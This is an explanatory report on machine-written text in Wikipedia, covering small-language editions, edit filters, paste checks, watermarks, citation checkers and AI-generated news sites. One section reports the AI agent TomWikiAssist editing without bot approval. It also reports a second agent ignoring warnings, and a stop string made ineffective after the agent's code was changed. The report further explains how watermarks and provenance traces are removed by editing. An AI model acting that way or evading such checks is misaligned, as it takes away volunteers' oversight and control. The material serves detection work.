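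Outsiders had noticed something odd about the Scots Wikipedia. In 2014 a Slate journalist wrote that it read like a transcript of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent, and reported that a Wikipedia editor had proposed closing it, believing it was a practical joke. But people who can't read Scots may find genuine Scots funny too, so they suspected the whole edition rather than one author's mistakes.

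After the press reported the story, Scots speakers and editors from other editions reviewed the articles and deleted most of the teenager's work. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021 and now has about 34,000. Publicity brought in people who could read the text, but seven years late. In November 2026 Scots Wikipedia had three administrators.

The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, second only to English. Bots created nearly all of them. The main one was Lsjbot, which Sverker Johansson of Sweden wrote to produce short articles about species and places. Lsjbot, which doesn't use an LLM, was at one point creating 10,000 articles a day across several editions. Cebuano Wikipedia has about 245 active users, or one for every 25,000 articles. If they divided the articles equally and spent one minute on each, every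 user would need more than 400 hours to look through their share once.

Lsjbot also wrote a large part of Swedish Wikipedia, but Johansson stopped creating articles there after the editors' opinion shifted. He also stopped on the Wikipedia in Waray, another Philippine language, when its editors couldn't reach a consensus. The strength of bot approval as a check depends on the group of volunteers who give it.

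The Cebuano text has different faults from the Greenlandic text. Lsjbot fills in sentence patterns with data, so a Cebuano speaker can check the wording of each pattern once. The main complaint has been that the articles contain little information. A machine translator, by contrast, can make a new mistake in every sentence. The Scots teenager's errors were more like the translator's, and people had to read article after article to fix them.

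All three editions had too few people to read what others added, whether it came from a translator, a teenager or a bot. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't ruin every small edition, because someone also has to add a lot of bad text. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran automatic cleaning filters on every edition except English and sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived. The top tier included 113 editions in languages with very little data for training language software. The researchers take this as a sign of dedicated moderators, which may be too generous, because the filters look for repeated text and the wrong alphabet. Most of the teenager's Scots would have passed, and so would much of the nonsense in Greenlandic.

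### From Wikipedia to translators and back

Bad text in a small edition may also do harm outside Wikipedia. The feared loop has four steps:

1. Someone adds poor machine-translated text to the edition.
2. Developers use the edition as training data, because little other text exists in the language.
3. A translator or LLM learns the mistakes.
4. People use it to write more articles for the same edition.

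The Greenlandic edition provides evidence of the first step, and the second is well supported in general. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on LLMs and languages other than English, lists Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings among the usual sources of clean text for languages with little data. According to Tatariya and colleagues, Google's multilingual BERT, an influential early language model, was apparently trained on the unfiltered Cebuano edition. The second step is less certain for Greenlandic. Greenlanders use the language in every part of daily life, so a few hundred short encyclopedia articles may be only a small part of the text developers can collect.

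The third step has been tested, though mostly on repetitive text and not on bad translations. Tatariya and colleagues' filters removed characters from scripts that a language doesn't use, then exact copies of articles, then near-copies. To find near-copies, they broke each article into small pieces and compared the sets of pieces, *A* and *B*:

similarity = (pieces in both *A* and *B*) / (pieces in *A* or *B* or both)

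Two articles counted as near-copies if their similarity was above 0.85. In total, the filters removed 29% of all non-English articles. Removing near-copies alone cut 80% of Cebuano articles. Removing exact copies cut almost 60% of articles in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Many of those copies contained only the word for "Reference".

The researchers then trained small language models in 50 languages, once on all the text and once on what the filters had left, and tested them on sorting sentences by topic. For most languages the two versions scored within five percentage points of each other, so the discarded text had made little difference. The Cebuano model did 12% better without the discarded text. But the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, did 12 points worse after the filters removed more than half of an edition with only 13,000 articles. When a language has that little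 text, training a model from scratch seems to require even the repetitive part. When the researchers started instead from a model already trained on many other languages, the same filtering improved the Acehnese score by 8 points.

Bad translations are harder to study this way, because each one is different. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), which examines Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, cites an earlier experiment in which models trained on bot-made or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on human-written ones. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites work showing that LLMs tuned on translated text develop a weaker preference for natural, idiomatic language. These results are good evidence that translated training text can make a model worse, but they don't show how much a few thousand nonsensical articles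 would harm a machine translator.

Only part of the fourth step is documented. People clearly do paste machine translations into small editions, but it is an inference that the mistakes in those translations came from Wikipedia. None of these studies traces a single error from Wikipedia into a machine translator and back. A machine translator for a language with little training data will be poor even if all of that data is perfect, and the early Greenlandic ones may simply have had too little.

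Bad Wikipedia text may also spread through the programs that sort web pages by language. *Lost in Translation* reports that for many small languages, about 95% of the web text labelled as that language is mislabelled. Tatariya and colleagues point out that one widely used sorting program learned its languages from Wikipedia. A program that learned Scots from the teenager's articles could plausibly collect more English with odd spellings and label it Scots, but this is an inference.

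Even if every step holds, the errors need not grow without limit. Suppose a translator gets 20% of sentences wrong when it learns from perfect text, and half of the error rate in its training text carries over into its output. Reviewers correct a share *r* of the wrong sentences before the next translator learns from the result. If *e* is the share of wrong sentences in one round, the share in the next is:

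next *e* = (1 − *r*) × (0.2 + 0.5 × *e*)

With no reviewers, the share rises from 20% to 30%, then 35%, and levels off at 40%. If reviewers correct half of the errors each time, it levels off at about 13%. The long-run share falls by two thirds rather than half because later translators have fewer errors to copy. These numbers are invented, and real translators also learn from other text, which would weaken the loop.

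### Filters, closure and new communities

Developers can break the loop at the second step by filtering what they collect. This works well on Lsjbot's near-copies, but machine translations are much harder to filter out. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained on one subject area or translation system often fail on others, especially when the language has little data or the translation system is new to them. Small editions therefore can't rely on software to make up for a lack of reviewers.

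Closing an edition stops people from adding to it, and a language may be better off with no Wikipedia than with one full of nonsense. But closure doesn't remove text that developers have already copied into datasets, and it takes away a place where speakers could write. The Greenlandic decision partly makes up for that loss by keeping the remaining content in the Incubator.

Dormant projects in the Incubator can be revived. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes a project in an indigenous language of El Salvador that spent 16 years there and was dormant for many of them. A group revived it by organising speakers and teaching them the technical skills, and it became a full edition in January 2026. For 2025–26, the Language Diversity Hub, a Wikimedia volunteer network, chose 12 languages for mentoring, eight of which were still in the Incubator.

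A project in the Incubator must show that it is viable and that speakers want it before it can become an edition. This seems a better time to look for reviewers than after thousands of articles have appeared. However, a project can make a lot of progress through one enthusiast's work. In Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020), a contributor to the edition in Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland, says he had written for it every day since February of that year. If someone like that leaves after the launch, the edition may be left with few or no reviewers, as Greenlandic was.

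### The case for assisted translation

Small editions would also lose a lot by refusing all machine help. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia articles, points out that editors in African languages with few resources struggle to write articles partly because they lack sources in their own languages. It argues that such communities would "clearly benefit greatly" from tools that help them. Korean Wikipedia's experience with WikiVault partly supports this, but the tool's users could all read its output, and even they built up a backlog.

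Machine translation would probably help a smaller edition less than a larger one. It saves a fluent speaker time only if correcting the draft is quicker than writing the article, and drafts tend to be worst in the languages with the least training data. It is hard to tell from the research how bad a draft has to be before correcting it takes longer, because most of the studies in *Machines in the Margins* used only English articles.

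The review suggests making more use of Wikidata, a Wikimedia database that stores facts independently of any language. A program could insert these facts into sentences written by local speakers, who would then need to check each sentence pattern once instead of every article. A handful of people could do this. The articles would be much like Lsjbot's, with correct grammar but very little content, and the speakers would still have to decide how many they wanted.

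## Software that flags machine-written text as it is submitted

Small editions can't recruit reviewers quickly, but all editions run on the same software, so a check built into the editing page can reach all of them at once. Since December 2025, volunteers and Wikimedia Foundation staff have added several checks that look for signs of chatbot use before a reviewer sees the edit.

Most of these checks use provenance signals, which are evidence of where a text came from, not whether it is true. AI detectors infer the origin from the prose. The newer checks look for traces left by a chatbot or its website.

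### Edit filters

An edit filter is a set of conditions that Wikipedia's software checks each time someone tries to save an edit. The conditions can refer to the added text, the page and the account, including its number of edits. For example, a filter might match when an account with fewer than 50 edits adds one of the citation codes that ChatGPT has sometimes left in its text since February 2025, according to The Decoder.

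The volunteers who write a filter also choose what happens when it matches:

| Action | What the contributor sees | What reviewers get |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing | An entry in a list of matches |
| Tag | Nothing while editing | A label beside the edit in the page history and recent changes |
| Warn | A message, after which they can still save | A log entry |
| Block | A message that the edit can't go through | A log entry for the attempted edit |

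A cautious way to introduce a filter is to have it only log matches at first, so volunteers can see which innocent edits it catches. A filter that wrongly matched one in 1,000 of English Wikipedia's 142,000 daily edits would raise 142 false alarms a day.

English Wikipedia has had a filter for possible AI-generated text since 5 December 2025, and one for possible AI-sourced citations since 16 September 2026. Citations can reveal chatbot use when the prose doesn't. For instance, ChatGPT tends to add its name to web addresses, and a filter can search for that exact string. Such a link doesn't show who wrote the text, so it is better to tag the edit than to block it.

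### LLM Paste Check

An edit filter examines only what someone is trying to save. LLM Paste Check, part of Wikipedia's visual editor, acts earlier, when a contributor pastes text. Text copied from a web page usually includes some of the page's underlying code (HTML), and the code from chatbots' websites has recognisable features. If the check finds those features, it warns the contributor. It has been on by default on English Wikipedia since 24 September 2026 and on all other editions since 8 October.

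Foundation staff first examined this HTML in November 2024 and later looked again to decide whether it was stable enough to use. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check* records that popular chatbots still added the metadata, but that it kept changing. The Foundation's Editing Team therefore expected the check to miss some pastes, but went ahead because it thought the check would still alert reviewers to suspicious edits and give newcomers some "productive friction". The team expected the programming to be fairly easy and the warning's wording to be harder, partly because each edition has to choose which of its own rules to cite.

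In the version that volunteers tried before the launch, the software displayed a card about potential AI-generated content and turned the suspect passage yellow. The contributor could remove the text or keep it. The team planned to ask contributors who kept it to explain why. One tester pointed out that many people use chatbots because they aren't fluent in English, and suggested that the card could direct them to the Wikipedia in their own language.

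The card appeared for text from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not every time, depending on the chatbot, the device and how the tester had copied the text. On a phone, a long paste could push the card off the top of the screen. These reports come from a few volunteers trying a prototype, so they don't give a detection rate for the finished tool.

### How people respond to a warning

The best evidence on contributors' reactions comes from the ordinary Paste Check, a prompt meant to prevent copyright violations. People see it when they paste text from another website, and they are asked whether they wrote the text. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Paste Check* reports a controlled trial on 22 wikis in October and November 2025. Some contributors saw the prompt, while a control group made qualifying edits without seeing it.

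| Share of edits adding new content that other editors reverted | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| Desktop | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| Mobile web | 15.5% | 18.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The Foundation's analyst put the probability that the prompt reduces reverts at 85.6%. The mobile figures show the opposite pattern, but they are based on far fewer edits.

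Few people abandoned their edits because of the prompt. The share of edits that people finished fell by 1.2 percentage points, a relative drop of 1.9%, which wasn't significant either. The team had planned to pause the rollout only if the share fell by 20% or more.

The share of edits that people finished fell by 1.2 points, or 1.9%, which implies that they finished about 63% without the prompt. Out of 1,000 edits started, they would publish about 632 without the prompt and 620 with it. Other editors would revert about 66 and 53 of those, leaving about 566 in both cases. So if the measured differences were real, Wikipedia would have lost almost no good edits because of the prompt, although chance could also have produced this result.

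Contributors kept the pasted text in 56% of the edits where they saw the prompt. Some had written the text elsewhere and others probably ignored the question, so this figure is not a false positive rate. Contributors may respond differently to the LLM version, because on English Wikipedia it warns about text that is mostly forbidden, while someone who sees the ordinary prompt may own the text and be free to add it.

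### Why the traces are precise but easily lost

Searching an edit for a known code takes a computer almost no work, and the result gives a reviewer something definite to check. People rarely type such a code by accident. In an invented example, 5% of 10,000 edits are machine-written, and such a code remains in 30% of those and appears in 0.01% of the others. The software would flag 150 edits correctly and about one wrongly. The 78% accurate prose detector from the earlier example would flag 390 correctly and about 2,090 wrongly.

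A correct flag doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. A contributor may have used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in their own paragraph, or to translate text and then checked the translation. A reviewer still has to ask what the chatbot did.

These signals are weak because they are separate from a text's wording. Retyping the text or cleaning up its formatting removes them, and people do both for innocent reasons. A program that sends its own text to Wikipedia may never create them. A chatbot company can also remove a signal from all its users' text by redesigning its website.

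Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. In the invented example, 350 of the 500 machine-written edits carry no trace, so the chance that an unflagged edit is machine-written falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company's public tool for verifying images likewise draws no conclusion when it finds no signal, because uploading a file or changing its format can remove its metadata.

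### The AI agent TomWikiAssist

An AI agent is a program that uses an LLM to carry out tasks with little or no human direction. In the first week of March 2026, an agent named TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety and long-term forecasting. It wrote articles titled "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that could have passed a casual review.

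The filter for AI text had been running for three months, but according to press accounts, volunteers who patrol new pages recognised the agent's writing as machine-written and raised the matter on 6 March. ForkLog reports that a volunteer called SecretSpectre asked the account about the writing, and the account replied that it was an AI agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, software that lets an LLM act autonomously.

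Lebleu then blocked the account under the rule against unapproved bots. The guideline of November 2025 already ruled out generating new articles from scratch, and the broader ban came two weeks later. The bot rule was much easier to apply than either, because administrators needed to know only that a program was editing without approval, which the account had told them. They didn't have to check any claims against their sources.

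Editors still had work to do after the block. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, and within a week the editor who had imposed the block asked the agent there what it was for. Its long answer named its supposed operator, which raised a privacy problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) describes the operator as chief technology officer of a company called Covexent.

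Another editor posted a string of characters designed to stop the agent by triggering Claude's safety features. The string had worked before the block, but this time the agent responded with a complaint about the editor's conduct. The editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. After the complaint, the account also lost access to its talk page, and the agent published blog posts about the dispute.

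A few articles had taken up a lot of volunteers' time. More than 36 editors wrote over 140 comments in a wider discussion of AI agents that had begun in February. Some argued that the existing rule on bot-like editing was enough. Others replied that the rule was meant for fast, high-volume bots, whereas an agent can edit at a human pace.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles and ignored warnings. This is a problem for any tool that relies on warnings, because a warning works by making a person reconsider. LLM Paste Check, which came out six months later, would probably not have caught either account, because an agent doesn't need to copy text from a chatbot's website. Edit filters check a program's edits too, but they catch only text that contains something they recognise. TomWikiAssist was also fairly easy to notice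 because it created new articles, which patrollers look at one by one. They pay much less attention to a paragraph added to an old article.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark could help flag text posted by agents, because it is part of the wording and doesn't depend on how someone posts the text. The EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, and they had until 2 December to make older models comply, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports. OpenAI announced its method for marking text, textGrain, on 5 October.

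An LLM often has several equally good options for the next word and picks one at random. A watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to influence that choice. In an interview for China Science Daily's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, gave a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally common, so readers notice nothing, but someone with the right key can count how often the text uses the words that key favors.

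If a passage contains *n* such choices, human-written text will match the key in about half of them, with a typical random variation of 0.5√*n*. Watermarked text will match in about 70%. The gap between the two, measured in units of that variation, is:

(0.7*n* − 0.5*n*) / (0.5√*n*) = 0.4√*n*

With 25 choices the gap is 2, and a detector that wrongly flags no more than 1% of human-written passages would find only about a third of the watermarked ones. With 100 choices the gap is 4, and it would find about 95%.

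OpenAI's detector also works better on longer passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). Detection was much worse for mathematical text because it leaves less choice of words. The same problem would affect Wikipedia, whose articles are full of names, dates and titles. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one next word is correct, so the watermark cannot be added there.

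Editing weakens the watermark too. In a test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Later edits by other people on Wikipedia needn't affect detection, because a reviewer could test the first version a contributor saved.

For now, volunteers can't run that test themselves, because OpenAI gives access to its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The Wikimedia Foundation could apply for access, but the detector would find only OpenAI's watermark. Anthropic has its own key and plans a separate detection service. Wikipedia would benefit from a single detector for all providers, and the European Commission (2026) includes the feasibility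 of one among its criteria for judging such techniques.

OpenAI's coverage is also narrow. The company is introducing watermarks by default only for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, while many contributors to English Wikipedia live elsewhere. If 150 of 1,000 new pages were machine-written but only 20 came from watermarked ChatGPT sessions, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would find 19 of those 20 and mistakenly report a watermark in about 10 of the other 980. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes, and long articles contain enough word choices to allow one.

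A watermark detector would also flag some text that English Wikipedia's ban permits. A permitted translation carries a full watermark because the LLM chose every word. Permitted copyedits would rarely trigger the detector, because an LLM that corrects only spelling chooses few words and leaves little or no watermark. Anthropic adds that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

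Whether an agent's text carries a watermark depends largely on which company made its model. Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide, so if a successor to TomWikiAssist ran on a newer Claude model, any long article it wrote would carry the watermark. Developers who build agents on OpenAI's models usually reach them through its programming interface, where the watermark stays off unless the developer turns it on.

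## Checking claims when sources may be machine-written too

A watermark could show that a chatbot wrote an article's text, but reviewers would still have to open the sources to check whether they support the claims. The article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once contained an AI-written passage with references in German and French. 林 reports that the sources were real but off-topic, and that the French one was about a different organism.

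To check a reference like this, a reviewer has to confirm that the source exists, is reliable, concerns the subject, and supports the sentence that cites it. If the source fails any of these checks, the reviewer can stop.

### What software can do at each step

Checking whether a cited source exists is the easiest step to automate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a comparison of LLMs as citation checkers, used a program for this step instead of an LLM or a person. The program requested each cited page and recorded whether the server delivered it.

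A reference without a link, such as a book or an old journal article, needs a database search. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks up similar real publications and has an LLM compare the details. It sorted physics citations into exact, slightly wrong and seriously wrong with 88.9% accuracy. Simply asking a chatbot whether a reference is real works much worse. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 LLMs on 100 references, half of them invalid, and let them search the web. They were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The only one that scored above 50% caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

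A person has to judge whether a source is reliable by considering who published it and how they check their facts. But once editors have judged a website, software can apply their judgement to every later citation of it. *Citation Watchlist* (Harej and Ocaasi, 2024) describes a script that puts a symbol beside recent edits that add links to sites listed as questionable, though it can't flag a site that nobody has listed.

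The beetle references failed because they weren't about the beetle. A program can search an online source for the species name, and an LLM can summarise one in French for a reviewer who reads only English. If a source exists only in print, someone has to get hold of a copy.

A source can also concern the right subject and still not support the sentence, like the book that mentioned the La Bourdonnaye family but didn't connect it with Trégomar. Checking for support is the hardest step to automate, partly because one sentence usually makes several claims. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a Wikimedia Foundation researcher gives the example of a sentence describing Soundgarden as one of the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, when it joined A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four claims in that sentence, and an average of 4.5 in the first 50 sentences examined. A source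 might confirm the signing and the year without calling A&M a major label. Many editors would accept that source, but an LLM told to verify everything might not.

### Sources that software can't read

The same researcher measured how many citations a program could assess at all, starting with 300 edits from December 2025 that Wikipedia's software had tagged as adding a reference. Eight edits had since disappeared. Another 41 had no usable pair of claim and link, in 20 cases because the citation had no web address. Of the remaining 251 sources, 192 loaded, 13 never responded, and 46 returned an error, mostly because the website blocked automated visitors. About another tenth seemed to load but contained only something such as a paywall notice or an abstract. The researcher concluded that software couldn't assess almost half of the citations, and expected this share to grow as more websites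 block AI companies' programs.

Archived copies may help, but Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* notes that some websites have started blocking the Internet Archive too. A checker must distinguish a blocked page from one that doesn't support the claim, or it will flag many good citations.

When the researcher tried a fairly small open LLM on 37 claims whose sources had loaded, it recognised unsupported claims well but was too strict with supported ones, misjudging five of them. In two cases, the program that extracted the text had left out the publication date. In two others, the LLM required proof of a minor detail, such as the singer Sabrina Carpenter being American. The fifth was borderline.

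A program that starts from footnotes also ignores sentences that have none. Many of these are in article introductions, which summarise the text below. Walden and colleagues therefore compared almost 50,000 claims in introductions with the body of the same article, and checked only claims in the body against the cited pages.

### SIDE

Before ChatGPT came out, researchers were already building software to compare claims with sources. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) presented SIDE, a system that looks for citations unlikely to support their claims and suggests replacements. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

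SIDE splits a cited page into passages, and a small language model scores how well each one supports the claim. The page gets the score of its best passage. SIDE also turns the claim and its context into search queries, runs them on a collection of 134 million web pages from August 2019, and scores the results in the same way. If one of these pages scores higher than the existing source, SIDE recommends it. The researchers trained the scoring model on existing Wikipedia citations, rewarding it for ranking the editors' chosen source above other search results. They gave it no examples of citations known to be bad.

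SIDE was tested on a mix of citations that editors had tagged "failed verification" and citations from Featured Articles. With the threshold set to catch 15% of the bad citations, about 90% of the flags were correct. Out of 100 bad citations, SIDE would therefore catch 15 and miss 85, and it would wrongly flag about two good ones. This makes it useful for choosing what to check first, but not for declaring an article sound.

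Many of the bad citations were also easy to spot because they linked to a newspaper's home page or a similarly general page. Just counting the levels in the web address was a surprisingly good way to find them. This would probably help less with chatbot citations, which often link to a specific, relevant page.

The researchers then showed paid online workers 2,016 claims for which SIDE had found a higher-scoring source. For the 10% of claims whose existing citations scored lowest, the workers preferred SIDE's source 70% of the time. But they often disagreed with each other (a kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement). They saw only the one passage SIDE had selected from each source, so they could have missed support elsewhere on the page.

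Wikipedia users were less enthusiastic. Scientific American reports that 21% preferred SIDE's citation, 10% preferred the existing one, and 39% had no preference. Among those who chose, about two in three picked SIDE's, which fits the workers' verdict. But Aleksandra Urman, a computational scientist whose reaction appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, pointed out that users were twice as likely to want neither source as to want SIDE's. An editor who wants neither still has to find a good source.

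### Contradictions between articles

Another approach is to compare Wikipedia's articles with each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE to do this (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). Given a fact, an LLM searches Wikipedia for related passages, reads them and decides what to look for next. It also looks up unfamiliar terms and distinguishes between people with similar names. CLAIRE then scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that something else on Wikipedia contradicts the fact.

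In one example, an article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received a title in 1515, while a table in another article wrongly dates the title to 1492. A reviewer who checked only the first article would have had no reason to look at the table.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real contradictions, so almost half the flags were wrong. The 23 make up 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. That share is a lower bound, because CLAIRE may have missed some.

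On a harder set of facts, CLAIRE had an AUROC of 75.1%, which means it gives a randomly chosen contradicted fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one about three times in four. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE. However, the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. In an ordinary article, the editors would spend more of their time checking passages that CLAIRE had wrongly flagged.

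Even when CLAIRE correctly identifies a contradiction, a person has to decide which statement is false, usually by reading the sources for both. CLAIRE also can't find an invented claim about a subject that no other article mentions.

### The volunteers' source checker

In *AI Source Verification*, Alaexis describes a tool that Wikipedia editors were using in 2026. An editor clicks on a footnote and chooses an LLM. The tool fetches the source and reports whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, with an explanation. For a paywalled or printed source, the editor can paste in the text. The tool works poorly when several footnotes support different parts of one sentence.

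Alaexis, an editor who built the tool from a colleague's earlier script, says it catches about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. These figures are for Claude, the most accurate of the LLMs Alaexis tried, and come from a small set of examples. In the same tests, only one reference in 20 to 50 had a real problem, so Alaexis warns that most flags will be wrong.

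It is unclear how much the choice of LLM matters. Alaexis wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that open models were only a little worse than commercial ones, but the tool's own page describes the commercial ones as significantly better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found no statistically clear difference among eight LLMs in judging whether a source supported a claim. But six LLMs had supplied the "correct" answers, so the test measured agreement among LLMs more than agreement with people.

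### Time saved after wrong flags

A tool can save time even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 citations and needs five minutes to read each source. The tool catches 70% of the unsupported citations and wrongly flags 15% of the others. The table compares a set in which 3% are unsupported, in line with Alaexis's tests, with a set in which a third are unsupported, roughly the share the Foundation's researcher found among beginners.

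| | 3% unsupported | One third unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 21 of 30 | 233 of 333 |
| Wrong flags | about 146 | 100 |
| Time to read every source | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| Time to read flagged sources | 14 hours | 28 hours |
| Time per bad citation found, without the tool | 167 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time per bad citation found, with the tool | 40 minutes | 7 minutes |

When bad citations are rare, seven in eight of the tool's flags are wrong, but the reviewer still finds each bad citation in about a quarter of the time it would take without the tool. The flags are right more often on beginners' work, but the tool saves proportionally less time there because the reviewer would have found many of the problems anyway.

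The table leaves out the time it takes to use the tool. If *w* is the number of minutes spent clicking and waiting per citation, *T* the time to read a source, *s* the share of citations the tool flags and *d* its detection rate, it saves time per bad citation found when:

*w* + *s* × *T* < *d* × *T*

If 3% of claims are unsupported, *s* is about 0.17, and the tool is worth using if *w* is below about 2.7 minutes. Clicking on a footnote and reading a short verdict should normally take less than that.

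For an article with 30 citations, one of them bad, the tool would flag about five, and the reviewer would have a 70% chance of finding the bad one in about 25 minutes. Five citations chosen at random would include it only 17% of the time. The 70% chance depends on software being able to read every source. If it can read only half, the chance falls to 35% unless the reviewer opens the rest by hand.

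The tool has made little difference to Wikipedia because it had only 14 active users in spring 2026. The Foundation has considered running such checks automatically. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, editors made 78,460 edits in December 2025 that added a citation through the visual editor. If software could assess half of those edits, it would check almost one a minute. If 3% of the citations were unsupported and the software were as accurate as the table shows, it would produce about 6,500 flags a month. Volunteers would need about 18 hours a day to read the flagged sources.

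The Foundation hasn't decided whether patrollers or newcomers should see the results. A patroller can ignore a wrong flag, but a newcomer may give up or delete a sound sentence. For this reason, Alaexis urged caution about turning the checks into an edit filter and suggested that a bot could instead tag doubtful citations or raise them on talk pages.

### French news sites generated by AI

SIDE and the volunteers' tool compare a claim with a source, but neither shows whether the source is reliable. LLMs have made this a bigger problem because they can also write the sources.

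Next, a French technology news site, has been compiling a list of French-language news sites whose content is mostly AI-generated. Its journalists identify them by eye. Next also offers a free browser extension that warns readers when they visit a listed site and lets them report others. Readers have submitted more than 5,000 reports. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote with the French association Wikimédia France, counts 1,000 such sites in January 2025 and almost 20,000 in November 2026.

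Next (2025) had listed 8,900 sites by December 2025, after nearly two years of investigation. The list has since grown by more than 30 sites a day, so the journalists can hardly have studied each one at length. The list's description has also varied, and in 2025 it covered sites that were AI-generated "in whole or in part", which could include some with real reporting.

The best evidence for the list's accuracy comes from an earlier version. In 2025, Next gave Wikipedia's volunteers a list of just over 800 AI-generated sites that the encyclopedia cited, and they found no wrong entries. If they checked all 800, the true share of wrong entries was probably below about 0.4%. Later entries may be less accurate, because Next added them much faster.

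Contributors can easily come across these sites while looking for a source. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), by GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next, reports that almost 40% of French people visit them. The study measured the audience of 232 sites that had ranked highly in Google Discover, which recommends articles on phones, or been recommended by Microsoft's news portal MSN.

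Some of the sites are open about how they work. Acrimed's *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA* quotes one local news site's legal notice, which states that a computer program writes the articles and that they go online without human review. A reviewer who found the notice could reject the source in a minute, but few people read the legal notice of a site that looks like a newspaper.

### Finding and removing the references

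In November 2026, Wikimédia France and Next announced that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the listed sites, or about 14 per site, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Software is suited to finding these references because it can compare the domain name in each one with the list without opening the page.

A match on the domain name doesn't prove that an LLM wrote the cited page. A site that is mostly AI-generated may have some human-written articles, and a domain can get a new owner. If a local paper closed in 2020 and someone else bought its address, a footnote from 2018 may cite a good report. Editors can compare the date of the footnote with an archived copy of the page. Matching also misses any site that isn't on the list.

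Volunteers are spending December 2026 cleaning up references to 31 of the sites, one site a day. If these sites have an average number of references, the month's work will cover only about 430 of the 30,000, so the volunteers would do best to start with the most cited sites. At five minutes each, cleaning up all 30,000 would take 2,500 hours.

Five minutes may not be enough, because deleting the footnote leaves the sentence it supported in the article without a source. An editor then has to find a reliable source, mark the sentence as needing a citation, or remove it.

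The partnership also aims to stop people from adding new references to such sites, which Truong reports happens every day. A filter that recognises listed domains could warn contributors before they save an edit, taking almost no volunteer time. But new fake news sites are cheap to set up, and the filter will miss them until they are added to the list.

### When the source supports an unfounded claim

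Suppose the article on the bridge engineer states that he designed a railway bridge in 1931 and cites a page on a local news site, but an LLM wrote that page and made up the bridge. The page names the same engineer, bridge and year, so a source checker would report full support, and a careful reader would agree. Only the reliability step can catch this, and little on the page would make a reviewer doubt it.

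The news site may also have taken the claim from Wikipedia. If a contributor adds an unsourced sentence and a program then rewrites the article as news, the next editor who looks for a source will find one that matches almost perfectly. Editors can detect this by checking the Wikipedia article's history. If the sentence was there before the news site published its page, the claim cannot have come from that page.

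Software that recommends sources could make such loops more common. SIDE searched web pages from 2019, before most of these sites could have existed. A similar system searching today's web would probably rank a machine-written copy of the Wikipedia article very highly, because it scores pages by how closely they match the claim.

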